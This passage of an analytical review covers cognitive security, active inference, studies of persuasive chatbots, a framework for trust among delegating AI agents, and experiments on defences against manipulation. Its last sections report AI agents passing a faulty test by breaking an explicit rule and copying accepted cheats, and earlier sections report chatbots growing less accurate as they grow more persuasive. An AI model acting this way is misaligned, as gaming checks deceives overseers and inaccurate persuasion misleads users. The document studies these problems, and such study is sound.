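Friston and colleagues gave one of the sentinels no knowledge of how to interpret what it saw, but let it hear the other two. After about 64 episodes, its judgements were indistinguishable from theirs. A sentinel that could not hear the others was still struggling after 512. Good teaching can save a lot of trial and error, at least when the teachers are honest and already understand the world correctly.

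One argument for action by platforms or governments is that if people already have more to assess than they can manage, teaching them to assess it more carefully adds to their work. *NIM-21* says that more than half of Americans get their content through applications designed to maximise attention and advertising revenue. Individual readers cannot change that design. During the Moscow hashtag flood, even a perfectly educated reader could not have found the instructions for the demonstration, but Twitter could have capped automated posts.

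Cordes and colleagues' example of personal finance supports the same conclusion. American investors can rely partly on advisers' legal duties to their clients, and on a rule from 2000 that restricts companies from telling favoured investors important news first. These protections spare people some of the checking that education would train them to do. In Friston and colleagues' account, too, beliefs can be shared only through an intact channel.

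COGSEC's objection is strongest against letting officials decide which statements the public may see, since they can be mistaken or dishonest and citizens then have fewer ways to find out. It is much weaker against a cap on automated posting or a duty to disclose, because neither requires anyone to rule on what is true. Such rules also complement education, because trained readers can do more with a channel that still works.

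COGSEC's statement of its position cites no evidence that education protects people. *NIM-21* acknowledged in 2021 that techniques for improving information environments were "not yet developed enough to inform reliably effective interventions". As the bank example shows, a convincing trial of media literacy, or of "prebunking" (warning people about manipulation before they meet it), would need to test people on genuine messages as well as false ones. Training that convinces the customer that forgeries are common lowers their belief in an emergency from 69 to 27 per cent. That is a success if forgeries are common, but if they are rare, the customer has learned to disregard genuine warnings. A trial that showed people only false messages would score both outcomes as improvements. A convincing trial would also need to test people again weeks or months later, because a fraudster can wait for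 the training's effects to fade. Without such results, putting education first is mainly a political judgement, possibly a good one, about who should have power over information.

### Cognitive sovereignty

*Cognitive Sovereignty & Active Inference in the State of Exception* (2023), also on Friedman's publication list, treats that power more philosophically. It reads the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's *Homo Sacer* through active inference. Agamben argues that Western politics rests on including "bare life", the natural life of the body, only by making an exception of it. In a state of exception, the sovereign suspends the ordinary law. The paper connects this with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which the accepted framework of a science enters a crisis and scientists eventually replace it. It proposes that in both cases an established order determines what counts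 as valid knowledge and action until a crisis forces somebody to choose outside that order. The paper uses "cognitive sovereignty" to mean the agency of whoever makes that choice.

The paper discusses the state of exception in terms of affordances, bare life in terms of variational free energy, and sovereign agency in terms of expected free energy. It also gives pseudocode for an entity called "Active Stateference".

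The first pairing is the most useful, because an emergency decree changes which actions are open to people, and a model can represent that by adding or removing policies. The second pairing, between bare life and free energy, is looser. Free energy has some connection with bare survival, since living things must keep their surprise within bounds to stay alive. But for Agamben, bare life is a condition that political power imposes on people, while free energy is a number calculated from a model, some beliefs and an observation.

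The third pairing nearly reverses Agamben's meaning, because an agent that minimises expected free energy follows a rule, while his sovereign is the one who can set the rule aside. The Philosophical Salon's *Agamben's "Configuration of Facts" and Foucault's "Regime of Truth"* adds that Agamben's later *State of Exception* treats the subject as a problem of law, not knowledge, which makes a translation into beliefs and observations even harder.

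These are analogies, and the paper more or less presents them that way, calling itself introductory and its pairings "concordances". They would become an argument if they implied something about emergencies that Agamben's readers did not already think. *Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* objects that once all law is suspended, Agamben has no criteria for saying what should replace it, so the outcome could as easily be totalitarian as democratic. Active inference cannot supply those criteria either. "Cognitive sovereignty" may still be a good name for something worth defending, a person's control over their own choices, but the case for defending it has to come from somewhere other than Agamben or active inference.

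### Tools for groups

The practical projects are closer to NIM than to Agamben, and most of them have so far produced documents. *TrustFinder* (Cordes, David and Friedman, 2022) recommends a design for a system in which people annotate web pages and documents together, based on feedback that dozens of experts gave to a University of Washington programme. The design stores a claim separately from each place where it appears, so a user can accept the claim and still warn others that a particular article supports it badly. Users link claims that support or refute one another, and rate the strength of each link and their own certainty from 0 to 1. They can work under pseudonyms, but must use their own accounts to make assertions about a claim.

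TrustFinder would also map where claims originate and how they spread. This addresses the sentinels' echo problem, because a reader could see that ten apparently independent reports all come from one source. Its trust scores are more vulnerable, because each workspace can set its own and a closed group could give top scores to whatever misled it. Outsiders would also have a reason to build up a good score before abusing it. *Leveraging Structured Trusted-Peer Assessments to Combat Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and Karger, 2022) starts from a similar complaint, that platforms' efforts against misinformation treat users as "mere consumers".

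*The Properties, Processes, and Perspectives Inter-Framework (P3IF)* (2023) is for organisations that already have too many frameworks. Requirements frameworks, which set out what an information system must do, have mostly covered the technical side of data security. P3IF adds a layer that translates between existing frameworks without replacing them, and extends their scope from the source of information to how people interpret it. It should show, for example, whether a hospital and a police force use "verified identity" differently. The paper proposes the method and analyses how common frameworks are related.

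CogNarr, short for Cognitive Narrative, is the most recent of these projects. According to the Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the Institute submitted a letter of intent to the Dana Foundation that month for a pilot of research fellow John Boik's system, which would support a community's discussion of a health issue. A tool called Story Graph would turn each participant's beliefs about the situation into an explicit model that other people and computers could query. The code was close to public release at the time.

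This would let organisers look for unknown knowns directly, by comparing what individual participants knew at the start with what the group used in its conclusions. It would also help a manipulator, because a Story Graph records the beliefs that an attacker in the conflict model otherwise has to guess.

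## AI that persuades people, and AI agents that can be manipulated

A chatbot can pick up what someone believes during a conversation and use it in its next reply, so persuasive AI is a security problem for the people who talk to it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also be manipulated by false messages into acting against the wishes of the people they work for. Friedman has written much more about protecting agents than about protecting people from chatbots.

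### Friedman's statements on AI policy

In June 2023, COGSEC, the Active Inference Institute and two other organisations sent joint comments on AI accountability to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The agency was looking for ways to ensure that AI systems work as claimed, and it received roughly 1,447 written responses (NTIA, 2023). Friedman classes the joint comments as work on both cognitive security and active inference.

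Six months later, Friedman signed an open letter with Friston, Scott David and 21 others, *A Natural AI Based on The Science of Computational Physics* (Clippinger, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). The signatories thought the potential for abuse and negligent use of large language models was enormous and "likely to dwarf those harms arising in social media contexts", but they called talk of superintelligence ill founded. They wanted public workshops where regulators could learn about the biological foundations of intelligence. They also expected biologically grounded AI to run on mobile devices "in the very near future" and vastly outperform centralised systems, but three years later, researchers who want the most persuasive AI available still use large language models.

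The letter warns of abuse in general terms but does not discuss persuasion. Friedman seems to have written little about persuasion elsewhere, so the evidence on chatbots comes from researchers who were not testing Friedman's ideas.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive conditions moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed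 at the start.

Presenting facts, or claims that sounded like facts, worked best. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

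In the same experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was instructed to use information. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, since instructing a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

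Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

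Participants could barely tell when an AI or human partner was making things up. Their sense that a partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Most of the AI's persuasive effect wore off, however, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

These results suggest a defence similar to a cap on automated posting, in which a platform limits how long a chatbot's political messages can be and how fast it can send them. This limit might also help with the overload that Cordes and colleagues describe. But it would slow accurate information as much as false information, and a propagandist running their own model could ignore it.

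### Prediction or redescription

In active inference terms, each claim is an observation, and a person who cannot tell true claims from false ones will update on both alike. The bank customer updated on the forged message in the same way. Active inference describes these results well enough, but deriving them from the theory is much harder.

If people treated every claim as independent evidence of equal weight, opinion would shift in proportion to the number of claims. The slowed AI moved opinion by 9.7 points with 12 claims, so the unrestricted AI's 37 claims should have moved it by roughly 30. They moved it by about 14, though the comparison is loose because a rating of agreement is not a probability. A modeler could assume that people discount later claims from the same source, or that they stop reading. Either assumption could be made to fit, and active inference gives no reason to prefer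 one in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest other possibilities, such as that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, but their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The weak effect of personalisation is harder to explain. Surprise depends on a person's own model, so one might expect arguments fitted to that person's beliefs to work much better than generic ones. Perhaps a few demographic details and an initial opinion reveal too little of someone's generative model, or perhaps a chatbot without these details soon learns what it needs from the person's replies. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. This would fit the second explanation, though conversation also leaves room for more claims.

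Active inference more easily accommodates the finding that changing people's minds is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults took part in experiments on real petitions. In the second experiment, a persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. They compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

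Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. An active inference model can explain this because it separates beliefs from the choice of a policy. A supporter already has suitable beliefs and preferences, so the conversation only has to make signing rank as the best available policy. But a modeler could also have explained the opposite result, by supposing that opponents who changed their minds were the keenest to act. To predict the result, the modeler would need estimates of each person's beliefs and preferences from before the conversation.

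### The Cognitive Integrity Framework

*Cognitive Integrity Framework* (Friedman, 2026) is about AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents. Each agent relies on what others report, including what they report about one another, so a corrupted belief (information that an agent holds and acts on) can spread through the system. Friedman models what happens to the beliefs and goals inside the system, whereas conventional filters inspect its inputs and outputs.

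In the framework, trust shrinks by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, at each delegation, so at most δ^d remains after d delegations. If δ = 0.8, for example, trust is at most 0.51 after three delegations and 0.41 after four. Agents that act only on instructions with a trust score of at least 0.5 would therefore not act on an instruction that had been delegated four times. With δ = 0.95, an instruction could still meet that threshold after thirteen delegations.

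This prevents agents in a chain from gaining more trust than they started with by vouching for one another. However, it penalises distance, which is only loosely related to dishonesty. A lie from a trusted neighbour scores 0.8, while a true report that has passed through three honest agents scores 0.51. The limit also requires a reliable count of delegations. It applies only within a single chain, so a system that added up the scores of several chains could still be fooled by one claim arriving through all of them, just as an echo could fool the sentinels.

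Friedman also provides rules for combining defences in series or in parallel, with bounds that multiply. Suppose one detector catches 70 per cent of attacks and another catches 60 per cent. If they fail independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. If the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one misses, together they miss 30 per cent, and the weaker detector adds nothing. The assumption of independence therefore matters a great deal, because two detectors built on the same language model could easily share blind spots.

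Extra detectors also raise more false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest messages, again independently, together they will flag 9.75 per cent. Among 100,000 messages of which 100 are attacks, the pair would catch 88 attacks and raise about 9,740 false alarms. Having to read them all would soon overload a security team, which is the problem cognitive security is supposed to prevent.

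The framework's third result is a tradeoff between stealth and impact, in which an attacker who must stay inconspicuous can do less damage. Pinsker's inequality, a textbook result, shows how such a bound can work, though Friedman's own theorem may differ. If an attacker keeps the distribution of messages within 0.02 nats of normal, measured by KL divergence, the probability of any given response can change by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. But divergence adds up over independent messages. After a hundred of them it reaches 2 nats and the limit rises to 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer constrains a patient attacker.

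Friedman sorts adversaries into five classes, Ω1 to Ω5: outsiders, threats at the system's periphery, threats at the level of a single agent, threats to coordination between agents, and threats to the system as a whole. Adversaries become more capable and harder to detect from Ω1 to Ω5. This is compatible with the tradeoff if the tradeoff applies to each adversary separately, because a more capable adversary can do more harm at the same level of stealth.

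The defences are cognitive firewalls, belief sandboxing, behavioural tripwires, provenance tracking and Byzantine consensus. In ordinary security usage, a sandbox isolates something until it is safe to use, a tripwire raises an alarm at forbidden behaviour, and provenance tracking records where information came from. Byzantine consensus lets computers agree even when some send false messages. In its classic form, with unsigned messages, it works only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Tolerating one faulty participant takes at least four in total, so the three sentinels would be too few.

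This work owes more to computer security than to active inference, which Friedman's abstract never mentions. The abstract refers to Byzantine fault tolerance, trust management, information theory and model checking (a method of testing a formal design against every state it could reach). The work is connected to active inference mainly by its subject, attacks on beliefs and goals. One could treat trust as an agent's estimate of how reliable a source is, as the conflict model does, but such an estimate should change with experience, and δ is fixed. The theorems can't be used to determine what δ should be, or whether real detectors fail independently. Friedman leaves computational validation to a second part and advice on deployment to a third.

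### Defences that backfire

Multiplying the effects of defences also assumes that none of them does harm. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. Aydin, an independent researcher, tested defences based on a protocol called "Think First, Verify Always" in 12,180 trials on seven AI architectures. The defences' effects ranged from a 96 per cent reduction in vulnerability to a 135 per cent increase.

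Those extremes come from different kinds of manipulation. The 96 per cent reduction was for emotional or otherwise slanted framing, where the defence helped some models and made others more vulnerable. The 135 per cent increase was for false statements in the material a model reads, where prompts to verify information at best made no difference.

A 135 per cent increase would take an attack's success rate from 20 to 47 per cent. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the model with this increase must have started at 43 per cent or lower, below the median of 56 per cent for that kind of attack. The defence therefore did the most damage to a model that was more resistant than most. If a team added another layer that halved successful attacks, and the effects multiplied, attacks would still succeed 17.5 per cent more often than with no defence.

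Friedman could fairly answer that these were instructions to the model, whereas the Cognitive Integrity Framework proposes changes to the system around it. A separate detector cannot confuse the model in the same way, and Aydin also recommends securing the sources of information rather than using generic prompts to verify. But the trials undermine the idea that a single effectiveness figure for a defence holds across models. They also raise a problem for treating people and AI agents alike, because advice that helps a person may leave an AI model worse off. In a separate study with 151 people, a three-minute lesson in the same protocol improved security decisions by 7.87 percentage points.

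### Cheating that spreads after rejection

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a different weakness in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw that cheat also cheated.

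Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6 per cent. The record labelled nearly all of them as rejected, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them, or 34 per cent, still cheated. The reviewer failed to prevent this because the other agents could still read the work it had rejected. Hiding that work would probably have prevented more cheating. When team agents had an empty record and were not told that work passing the tests would be accepted, only 4 of 68 cheated.

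Limiting trust would not have solved this either. A working cheat with no name attached raised cheating among single agents from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The agents may simply have learned a method that worked when every honest solution failed. Vaid also finds evidence that they took acceptance as permission, since copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when they were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An active inference model could represent the method as a new policy and the permission as a change in expected outcomes, but estimating how much each mattered would require Vaid's data.

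Nobody had tampered with these agents, and the cheating was in plain view, so limits on stealthy attackers do not help much. COGSEC's broad definition of cognitive security includes unintentional disruption, so it fits this case better than a hierarchy of adversaries does. The shared record worked a little like an ant trail, because each agent's work made the next agent more likely to take the same route. Consensus is also a weak defence when faults spread this way. In networks of 256 agents, cheating grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds on the first problem, close to the one-third limit for classic Byzantine consensus.

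Warnings from honest agents helped, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment with unlabelled work, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But after a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat carried no label. Replacing the agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent.

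The choice of model mattered more than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every task in Vaid's study was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Vaid recommends that developers test whether their models behave well when they can see other agents' graded work, because a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team.
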